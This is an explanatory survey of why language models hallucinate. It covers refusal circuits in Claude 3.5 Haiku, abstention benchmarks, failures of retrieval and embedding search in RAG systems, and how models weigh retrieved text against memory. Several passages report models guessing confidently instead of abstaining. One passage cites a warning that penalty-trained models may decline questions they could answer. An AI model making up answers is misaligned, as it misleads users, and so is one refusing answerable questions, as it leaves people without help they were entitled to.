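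In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, and it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

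When researchers asked a model which sport a person named Batkin plays, it apologized that it couldn't answer. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which is on by default because features active in almost any chat activate it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that mark a known name or a known answer suppress the group, and the model answers. When the researchers boosted those features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

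### A familiar name with an unknown detail

If recognising a name is enough to suppress the default refusal, a model should make mistakes about people it recognises but has little information about. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study.

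Karpathy's name activated some of the same features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly, and these features suppressed the "can't answer" features. Once the model started to answer, it had to produce a paper title, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible choice. When the researchers weakened the known-name features enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a misfire of the circuit.

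Ferrando and colleagues counted a film as known if the model got two facts about it right, even if it got others wrong, so a feature that tracks this kind of familiarity can't guarantee that the model knows the particular fact in the question. The parental-leave question might cause the same problem, since Portugal, contractors and parental leave are all familiar and only the company's decision is unknown. Neither group tested questions like this, or any question with retrieved documents.

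The evidence has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as *x*, and they saw weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. A recognition check of this kind does exist in several small models from 2024, but it isn't known how many everyday errors it explains or whether the largest current models work the same way.

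### Reasoning training and abstention

If training makes a model more willing to guess, testing it before and after should show it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *AbstentionBench*, a test of 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or omit essential information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but doesn't give the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard test problems and deleted everything before the final question.

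A response counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, including by pointing out what was missing. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and its judgements matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

The researchers compared two reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. They often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

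The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, but Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open project that publishes a copy of its model after each stage of training. Training on example replies and human preferences improved abstention on most types of question, but not where the context left out key details. That exception matters for grounded systems, because the passages they retrieve may omit the needed fact. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that software confirmed were correct, and abstention declined. The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct answers pushes models towards definite replies, as one would expect from the scoring argument.

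When researchers raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy increased, but its ability to decline to answer when it should stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that the final answer left out, so the models had some relevant information and didn't use it.

Later tests had mostly similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and finds that the reasoning models are worse at abstaining. As the title indicates, rewarding shorter, more efficient reasoning improved abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gives models a picture and an instruction for a robot. Six frontier models declined 41.3% of the instructions that referred to a missing object, but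 only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. In the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect, and more reasoning effort led to fewer abstentions.

Reasoning models may still detect the problem internally. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that the internal signal for a missing premise survives reasoning training, and that ten steps of further training on the model's own output restored abstention. If so, this part of the problem may take fairly little training to fix. But a model can detect a missing premise in a mathematics problem from the text, while detecting that it lacks a fact about the world requires it to assess its own memory.

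Reasoning training doesn't always produce a model that guesses. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini reason before they answer, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%. Whether a model guesses probably depends more on what its training rewards than on whether it reasons.

### Objections to the incentive account

Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable however developers score their models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that lists all possible models and inputs, then defines the correct answer to input number *i* as something different from what model number *i* writes. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but under its definition "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, because the correct answer differs from whatever the model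 writes. A second proof, in which the model may only reply yes or no, uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. These results show that no model can answer everything correctly. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list grading that rewards guessing as one of four causes of hallucination.

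Abstention will still matter even if better models with web search can eventually answer nearly everything, because some questions have no available answer, like the one about contractors in Portugal. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about grading applies equally to models with retrieval, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. A model also doesn't need to be large to recognise gaps in its knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

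A harder objection is that the proof shows what grading rewards, not what made today's models guess. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), a co-author of the work, calls it "entirely theoretical". The later experiment with four models showed which scoring rules would favour a consistency check, but it didn't train any models. Pretrained models also guess before anyone has graded their answers, as with Michael Batkin and pickleball, so grading can at most explain why later training doesn't stop the guessing. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so leaderboard scores aren't the only factor in which models get released. The best evidence that rewards do affect guessing comes from the last stage of Tülu 3, but that stage also introduced new training data. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, changing only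 the penalty for errors, but none of the studies discussed here did that.

Penalties might also make models too cautious. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model taught to say "I don't know" may decline questions it could answer correctly. The scoring rule discourages this, because a model that declines when *p* is above the threshold gives up an expected p − L(1 − p) points. With L = 1, a model that is 90% likely to be right loses 0.8 points on average by declining. But the rule works well only if the model's estimate of *p* is accurate, and the results at high penalties suggest that it often isn't.

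People who use a chatbot rarely state a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests are closer to real use in this respect, and they acknowledge that their three outcomes leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess". A company can still give its own assistant a standing instruction on when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a prompt improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions, though they doubt that it makes the models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

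## How a search fails to supply the answer

A search can fail because the knowledge base lacks the needed fact or because it ranks other passages above the one containing that fact. In both cases, the model receives a full set of passages that look relevant.

### What a similarity score measures

A vector search returns its *k* highest-scoring passages for any question at all, because no step checks whether a passage contains the answer. A small calculation shows why the wrong passages can score well. The numbers in a real embedding have no simple individual meanings, but suppose that each text has just five numbers, which measure how much it concerns parental leave, Portugal, Spain, contractors and employees. The question about contractors in Portugal might have the vector *q* = (2, 1, 0, 1, 0). Its cosine similarity to a passage *d* is

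cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the vectors. For the policy on employees in Portugal, with the vector (2, 1, 0, 0, 1), the dot product is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Both vectors have length √6, so the similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parental leave for employees in Portugal: 140 days | (2, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.83 |
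| Parental leave for contractors in Spain: 30 days | (2, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.83 |
| Office hours for employees in Portugal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.29 |
| A notice that rules on parental leave for contractors in Portugal will follow later | (2, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

The two leave policies are near misses, meaning passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. The notice gets a perfect score even though it doesn't state a number of days. A real embedding might reflect whether a text contains a number, but the score would still depend mostly on the subject.

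*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested a search of 950 Wikipedia passages with 300 questions. A third of the questions had an answer in the passages, a third were about the subject of a passage that didn't answer them, and a third came from articles the researchers had left out. The best-matching passage's similarity to the question averaged 0.60 for the answerable questions, 0.56 for the unanswerable ones on a covered subject, and 0.44 for those from the missing articles.

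The gap of 0.04 between the first two groups is smaller than the typical variation within each group. A randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen on-topic unanswerable one only 68% of the time, compared with 97% when the other question comes from a missing article. A minimum score can therefore help with questions from missing articles but does little against on-topic unanswerable ones. The researchers used one embedding model. They also didn't check whether other passages answered some of the "unanswerable" questions, so the true separation may be somewhat better.

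### Gaps in the documents and in the passages

Several different problems can leave the model with only near misses, and each tends to leave a different trace:

| Cause | In the parental-leave example | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No document | Nobody wrote the policy | Every passage lacks the same detail, however one words the search |
| Outdated document | The policy gives 20 days, but the company has since changed it to 30 | The passage fits the question, and only its date is wrong |
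| Bad split | The line "30 days" has lost its heading | The right document appears in the results, but not the passage with the fact |
| Different wording | The policy refers to "freelancers" at the "Lisbon office" | A search using the document's own words finds it |
| Several documents | The policy grants the legal minimum, and another document gives the number | The results cover one part of the question and nothing on the other |
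| Cut-off too early | The policy ranks 11th, and the search returns 10 | A longer list of results includes it |

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) collected real examples of errors from a system they built to resemble those in industry. One question was which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The documents didn't contain the answer, so no change to the search could have supplied it. But some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the model replied "The New York Stock Exchange".

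An outdated document is hard to notice because the search still finds a passage that answers the question, and the model reports it faithfully. Similarity scores don't reflect whether a policy is still in force. An old policy and its replacement would have almost the same vector, so a search could easily rank the old one first. Fixing this requires information outside the text, such as a date or version number that the software can filter on.

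Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built such a check for offline devices, which receive their documents in bundles. Each bundle carries a version number and an expiry date, and the device rejects any bundle that has expired or isn't newer than the one it already has. A simpler check, which verified only the publisher's signature and that the files were unaltered, accepted six of nine bad updates that the full check rejected. A signature proves who issued a document, but not whether it is current. Even with an expiry date, the device can't detect that a company changed its policy before that date.

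Splitting a document into passages can cut off the fact that answers a question or the words a search needs to find it. Leung and colleagues asked which platform Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The search returned passages from the correct document, but the split had cut off the sentence identifying the platform as one for online booking, and the model replied that the documents didn't specify a platform. In another case, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer described "the country" as facing the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the search gave it a low score because it didn't name the Philippines.

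Overlapping passages help with both problems, and so does splitting at headings and paragraph breaks instead of after a fixed number of words. A developer can also add the document's title and section heading to each passage before computing its vector, which would have put "Philippines" into the typhoon passage. Making passages longer adds unrelated material, which weakens the match and gives the model more to misread. Leung and colleagues recommend adjusting passage size and splitting by structure or meaning, but they don't measure how much each change helps.

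### Passages that exist but rank too low

Vector search can match "contractors" with a policy that says only "freelancers", but it can lose exact details such as proper names, which keyword search handles well. The usual keyword method is BM25, a formula that scores a passage higher for containing the question's words, especially rare ones.

The best method varies greatly from one collection to another. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that BM25 averages 0.419 on BEIR, a group of varied search tests, and the embedding model Nomic averages 0.521. Nomic leads by 0.598 to 0.285 on Natural Questions, but BM25 leads by 0.667 to 0.298 on Touché, where the task is to find arguments about disputed questions. This is a good reason to run both searches and merge the results. Leung and colleagues also suggest rewriting the question with synonyms or in different terms before searching, which works only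 if one of the new versions comes close to the document's wording.

A search can fail on a question that needs several documents even when every result is relevant. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing activities of two companies, all the top passages concerned only one of them. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test with 4,980 questions about intelligence reports, BM25 was the best search method. Its first ten results included at least one needed passage for 93–96% of questions, but on average only 78–89% of all the needed passages, depending on the type of question. A developer who counts any relevant result as a success would miss most of these failures.

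Incomplete search results often lead to wrong answers. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 failures on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. In 29 of the failures, incomplete search results had misled the model or left it to guess. One fix is to split the question into parts and search for each. Sometimes the searches must happen in order because the second depends on what the first finds. For example, if the leave policy grants contractors the legal minimum, the system has to retrieve the policy before it can search for what that minimum is.

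Returning more passages will include the right one if it ranks just below the cut-off. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the right passage in first place for 83% of answerable questions and in the first three for 98%. Returning five passages instead of three did not raise that figure. In the same study, a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, answered 45% of the questions correctly with one passage, 75% with three and only 52% with five. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also reports that longer lists contain the evidence more often, but that answer quality peaks at a moderate length.

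Reranking avoids part of this trade-off. The search returns a long list, then a slower model reads each passage together with the question and keeps the best few. Rerankers make mistakes too. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found both defendants' sentences, but the reranker put one below its cut-off. The language model then named the defendant who had received four years, although the other had received eight.

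### The limit on single-vector embeddings

Some failures may come from representing each passage with a single vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that vectors of a given size can't support every possible set of search results. Suppose there are *n* documents, and every document and question has a vector of *d* numbers and length one. For each set of *k* documents, some question should return exactly that set, and each document in the set should score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Then

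C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of *k* documents.

To prove this, take two different sets, *S* and *T*, and the question vectors that return them, u_S and u_T. Choose a document *i* that is only in *S* and a document *j* that is only in *T*, with vectors v_i and v_j. The first question scores *i* above *j* by at least 2γ, and the second scores *j* above *i* by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives

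(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

The difference between two vectors of length one has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*th power of the radius, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them can fit. There is one ball for each set, so the number of sets has the same bound.

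With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the vectors need at least 12 numbers for sets of 2 documents, 52 for sets of 10, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers, so the bound alone matters mainly for long result lists. But the bound is probably far too low. Weller and colleagues also ran a test without any text, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair of documents was the top result for some question. With 45 numbers per vector, this worked for up to 626 documents. Extending the trend gives about 4 million documents for 1,024 numbers and 250 million for 4,096, but this extrapolates far beyond 45 numbers, the largest size tested.

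The researchers then built LIMIT, a test in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing fewer than 50 things that the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as who likes quokkas. Exactly two profiles answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the test covers almost every pair. Recall is the share of the right profiles that a search returns:

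| Search method | Recall in first 2 | Recall in first 10 | Recall in first 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 (keywords) | 85.7% | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1% | 34.6% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (single vector) | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

Even with only the 46 relevant profiles to search, the best single-vector model had a recall of 54.3% in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found both profiles every time when given all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions at once, so the task isn't hard for a model that can read the texts. Keyword search depends on matching words. When the researchers replaced the things people liked in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's recall fell by about 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by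 39%.

The size of the vectors doesn't explain these scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five numbers per vector are enough for LIMIT if the gap between documents' similarity scores can be arbitrarily small. Document number *j* gets the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). For any two documents, some polynomial of degree four is positive at their numbers and negative at all the others, so using its five coefficients as the question's vector gives those two documents the highest scores. Weller and colleagues reply that this construction generally needs infinite precision. For document 50,000, the last number is about 6 × 10^18. But in their experiment with freely adjusted vectors, 12 numbers per vector were enough for the 46 profiles, while the models that failed on them use up to 4,096.

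S and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to unfamiliar material, since embedding models rarely see long lists of unrelated things a person likes in training. Further training on LIMIT raised one model's recall in the first ten results from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues tried something similar with another model, which reached only 2.8%, and they took this as evidence against the explanation. The two groups used different models and training data, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The training by S and colleagues also lowered their model's recall in the first 100 results on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, from 63% to 38%.

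In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the question's vector. They left the document vectors fixed and, for each question in 20 datasets, calculated a question vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. Recall with these vectors was above 95% on nearly every dataset, but it rarely exceeded 50% with the vectors that embedding models produced, even after further training. On BRIGHT, where matching questions to the right documents requires reasoning, a trained model had a recall of 98.2% for questions it had trained on and 24.5% for new ones. The 95% figure is a generous upper limit because the calculation used the correct answers, but it shows that the document vectors usually leave room for a much better search.

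A search becomes more likely to miss the right passage as the knowledge base grows, so uploading more documents can hide one that the search used to find. Suppose that a random irrelevant passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of outscoring the right one. Among 10,000 passages, the right one will usually come first. Among 10 million, about 100 others will outscore it, and a search that returns ten will miss it. When S and colleagues added a million unrelated web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific documents, the recall of single-vector search in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%.

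Multi-vector search, which stores one vector per token and matches each word of the question separately, is less prone to these problems. After training on LIMIT, the multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues tested had a recall of 99.8% on new questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some search tasks single vectors must be exponentially large, while multi-vector representations can be fairly small. However, multi-vector search needs a larger index and scores more slowly.

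LIMIT is artificial, and Weller and colleagues found no clear relation between scores on it and on BEIR. The benchmark may still resemble company documents more than an encyclopedia does. A handbook with separate rules for each country, type of contract and benefit contains many passages that differ in only one or two words, and the answer depends on those words. VentureBeat's report on the study advises developers to suspect the geometric limit if a system keeps returning only one of several relevant documents. Given the later findings, that symptom could equally come from a poor question vector or an early cut-off.

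### Absent evidence and evidence not found

If someone knows which passage contains the fact, a developer can check where the search ranked it. *A Systems-Level Analysis* separates three possibilities: the search never returned the passage, the software dropped it when assembling the context, or the model received it and still answered wrongly.

A failed search is harder to interpret when nobody knows whether the fact exists. The parental-leave question would return the same near misses whether the policy was missing or ranked 50th. A developer could test the search on a similar question with a known answer, such as the leave for contractors in Spain. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embedding models have blind spots for particular people, places and things, so a search that works for Spain may still fail for Portugal.

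A search with strict conditions gives a clearer signal when nothing matches. A request for passages that contain "parental leave", "contractors" and "Portugal" excludes both near misses, and it returns nothing if no passage contains all three terms. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system in which the model writes such requests itself. The model can combine terms with AND, OR and NOT or require an exact phrase, and BM25 ranks only the passages that meet the conditions. The comparison system used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, with a merged keyword and vector search. Both systems could search up to eight times per question.

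To test what happens when evidence is absent, the researchers took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the passages that supported the answers:

| Dataset | Declined, merged search | Declined, logical search | Wrong answer, merged search | Wrong answer, logical search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3% | 94.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 66.0% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
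| MuSiQue | 72.8% | 80.8% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 82.8% | 12.8% | 8.3% |

Across all 1,200 questions, wrong answers fell from about 154 to 99. The remaining 9–10% of replies were correct despite the missing passages, presumably because the model had memorized the fact or found it elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to failed searches being easier to notice. When several strict searches find nothing, the model has good reason to conclude that the evidence is missing, while a merged search keeps returning related passages that might support a guess. They also found that when the model reworded a search for the same information, the merged search tended to return many of the same passages. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They compared whole systems, which also had different instructions for using each search tool.

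Strict searches can also miss evidence that exists. In collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages that included the supporting passages, logical search led to correct answers for 78.4% of questions on average, compared with 80.7% for the merged search. The gap was larger on MuSiQue, where logical search scored 59.5% and the merged search 66.2%. The two were level when the collection was a full copy of Wikipedia, though weaker models still did worse with logical search. A search can return nothing because its terms don't match the document's wording. If the leave policy refers to freelancers at the Lisbon office, a search for "contractors" and "Portugal" will find nothing, and the model may report that the policy doesn't exist when it is in the knowledge base.

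## How a model weighs retrieved text against its own memory

After a search returns passages, the model can draw on both the passages and its weights. The two may disagree, or the passages may be irrelevant to the question. The answer then depends on how strongly each source affects the probability of the next token.

### How passages change the probabilities

Let *Q* be the question, *C* the retrieved text and a₁, …, aₙ the tokens of an answer *A*. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the probability of the answer as

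P(A | Q, C) = ∏ₖ P_θ(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, C, Q),

where θ stands for the model's weights. Adding passages changes *C*, but θ stays the same and appears in every factor.

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of a score that the model computes for it. The score of a token *t* is roughly a sum,

score(t) = x(t) + Σ A(t) + Σ F(t).

Here x(t) comes from the last token of the text so far. The terms A(t) come from attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, to the current position. The terms F(t) come from feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time and seem to hold much of the model's stored knowledge. A passage that states an answer can raise that answer's score through the attention heads while the feed-forward layers raise the score of a different, memorized answer. The A(t) and F(t) terms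 aren't independent, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put different sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the score of "Berlin":

| Text in front | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
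| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A change of −2.6 makes "Berlin" about 13 times less likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. "Berlin" can still be the most likely token if its original score was far enough above the others. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false claim did, although it suggests no other capital.

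### Documents that contradict the model

Researchers test whether a model follows a document or its own memory by editing the document to contradict something the model has learned. Wu, Wu and Zou did this in *ClashEval* (2024) with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked six models each question without a document, then with one that contained either the right answer or an altered one. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models used its answer about 90% of the time.

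The models were more likely to reject an altered answer if it was far from their own. In one example, the correct maximum dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the share of cases in which it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model.

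Newer models follow a short false statement even more readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. In a second version, the model first answered without the false sentence, and the next message presented that sentence as a new source that disagreed.

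| Model | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after answering first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% |

An ordinary RAG system resembles the first version, since the model sees the documents before it writes anything. In the second version, Claude followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. It did so for 72% of the questions about the most viewed Wikipedia subjects and 95% of those about the least viewed.

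The models' lack of knowledge doesn't explain how often they followed the false sentence. Without any document, they answered only 40–62% of these questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to give up. But in a variant where the prompt only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong.

A single sentence that states the answer is easy to copy. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used longer passages and multiple-choice questions. Some passages agreed with the model's own answer, and others contradicted it, either plausibly or absurdly. If the model's own answer was that boulders from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might say that the gravity of Mars had carved them, and the absurd one that a dance party had. When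 told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time if the passage agreed with its answer, 72% if the contradiction was absurd and 34% if it was plausible.

GPT-5.2's memory also affected its answers when it was told to use only the passage. It scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that matched its memory. When the task was only to copy the relevant sentence, contradictions between the passage and memory made little difference to any model, which probably explains why Jeripity Venkata's short sentences were so effective.

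Small changes in wording can also decide whether a model follows the retrieved text or its memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5 7B false claims about the colors of things. It followed 90% of the claims in the form "The grass is definitely purple" and 14% of those described in the prompt as an unverified rumor. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models and found that larger ones generally relied more on memory. But for Qwen3 14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. The rates in all these studies therefore describe a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who uses a different prompt would have to measure them again.

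None of this helps much with the outdated leave policy that gives 20 days instead of 30. Twenty days is plausible, and the model has no memorized figure to compare it with, so it will almost certainly answer 20.

### Unrelated and distracting text

Even a successful search usually returns some passages that don't help. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) distinguishes random passages from distracting ones, such as the near misses for the parental-leave question. It cites earlier work in which distracting passages reduced the quality of answers but random ones did not. Stronger search methods made this worse, because the irrelevant passages they returned were more distracting.

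Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy falls as more of the context becomes distracting. They gave models one passage with the answer and filled the rest of a long context, up to 128,000 tokens in all, with other text. Some of this filler was unrelated to the question, and the rest was distracting: Wikipedia passages on the same subject that did not contain the answer. As the share of distracting passages grew, accuracy fell steeply at first and then leveled off. For Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, 58% of the total drop in accuracy came from making the first tenth of the filler distracting.

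Their explanation starts from the fact that an attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide. Each token's share is the exponential of its match score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If a proportion *p* of the filler is distracting, the share that goes to the right passage is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

Each term in the denominator measures attention relative to the right passage, which counts as 1. The filler would add *a* if all of it were unrelated and *b* if all of it were distracting, and the rest of the prompt adds *c*. If distracting text draws 30 times as much attention as unrelated text, and *a* is large enough to ignore the 1 and *c*, the right passage keeps 1/(1 + 29*p*) of the share it would have with no distracting filler. That is 26% when a tenth of the filler is distracting and 3% when all of it is.

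Removing half of the distracting passages from a long context helps very little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the context, unless it removed nearly all of the distracting passages. One bad document can still do harm in the much shorter context of a typical system with ten passages. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 35.1% with documents that contained the answer to 22.8% when one of them was changed to a conflicting document.

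An agent that searches repeatedly can make the problem worse by basing its next query on a distracting passage. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes chemistry questions on which the search sometimes locked on to a similar but irrelevant group of compounds. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. Harder questions may explain some of that gap, since they would cause both more misdirected searches and more wrong answers.

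Completely unrelated text has less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between a false claim about a capital city and the question. The share of answers that followed the false claim rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, but fell by as much as 39 percentage points in one of the newer Ministral 3 models.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm from unrelated text to about ten attention heads in each model they studied, roughly 1% of the total. When unrelated text precedes the question, these heads attend less to the question and add less to the right answer's score. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the added text, the models regained on average 57% of the accuracy they had lost and kept most of the benefit of useful passages. This experiment tests cause directly, but only in open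 models that are small by current standards.

The strongest models seem to perform better. *IRB* (2026), an automatically generated benchmark, finds that frontier models do well whenever the top five results include all the needed documents, and that they stay robust when the documents conflict with their memory. It concludes that developers should improve the search first. This robustness is hard to reconcile with the 98% and 99% in Jeripity Venkata's test, unless "robust" mostly means that the models use a correct document when their memory is wrong.

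### Copying heads and stored knowledge

Even when given a correct document, a model sometimes makes claims the document doesn't support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason inside Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people have marked unsupported statements, and computed two kinds of score for each token the model wrote.

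The external context score estimates how much a new token draws on the documents. For each attention head, the researchers took the 10% of context tokens that received the most attention, averaged their vectors from the model's last layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's vector. The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. They converted the model's vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer, and measured how much the two sets differed.

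In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for supported answers than for unsupported ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, which raise the score of the tokens they attend to, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). In the later layers, the memory score was higher for unsupported answers. Unsupported answers thus tend to coincide with too little copying from the context and too much use of stored knowledge. In 77.5% of the unsupported cases, the heads attended to the relevant part of the document, so the model had usually found the right text but lost the information at some later point before answering.

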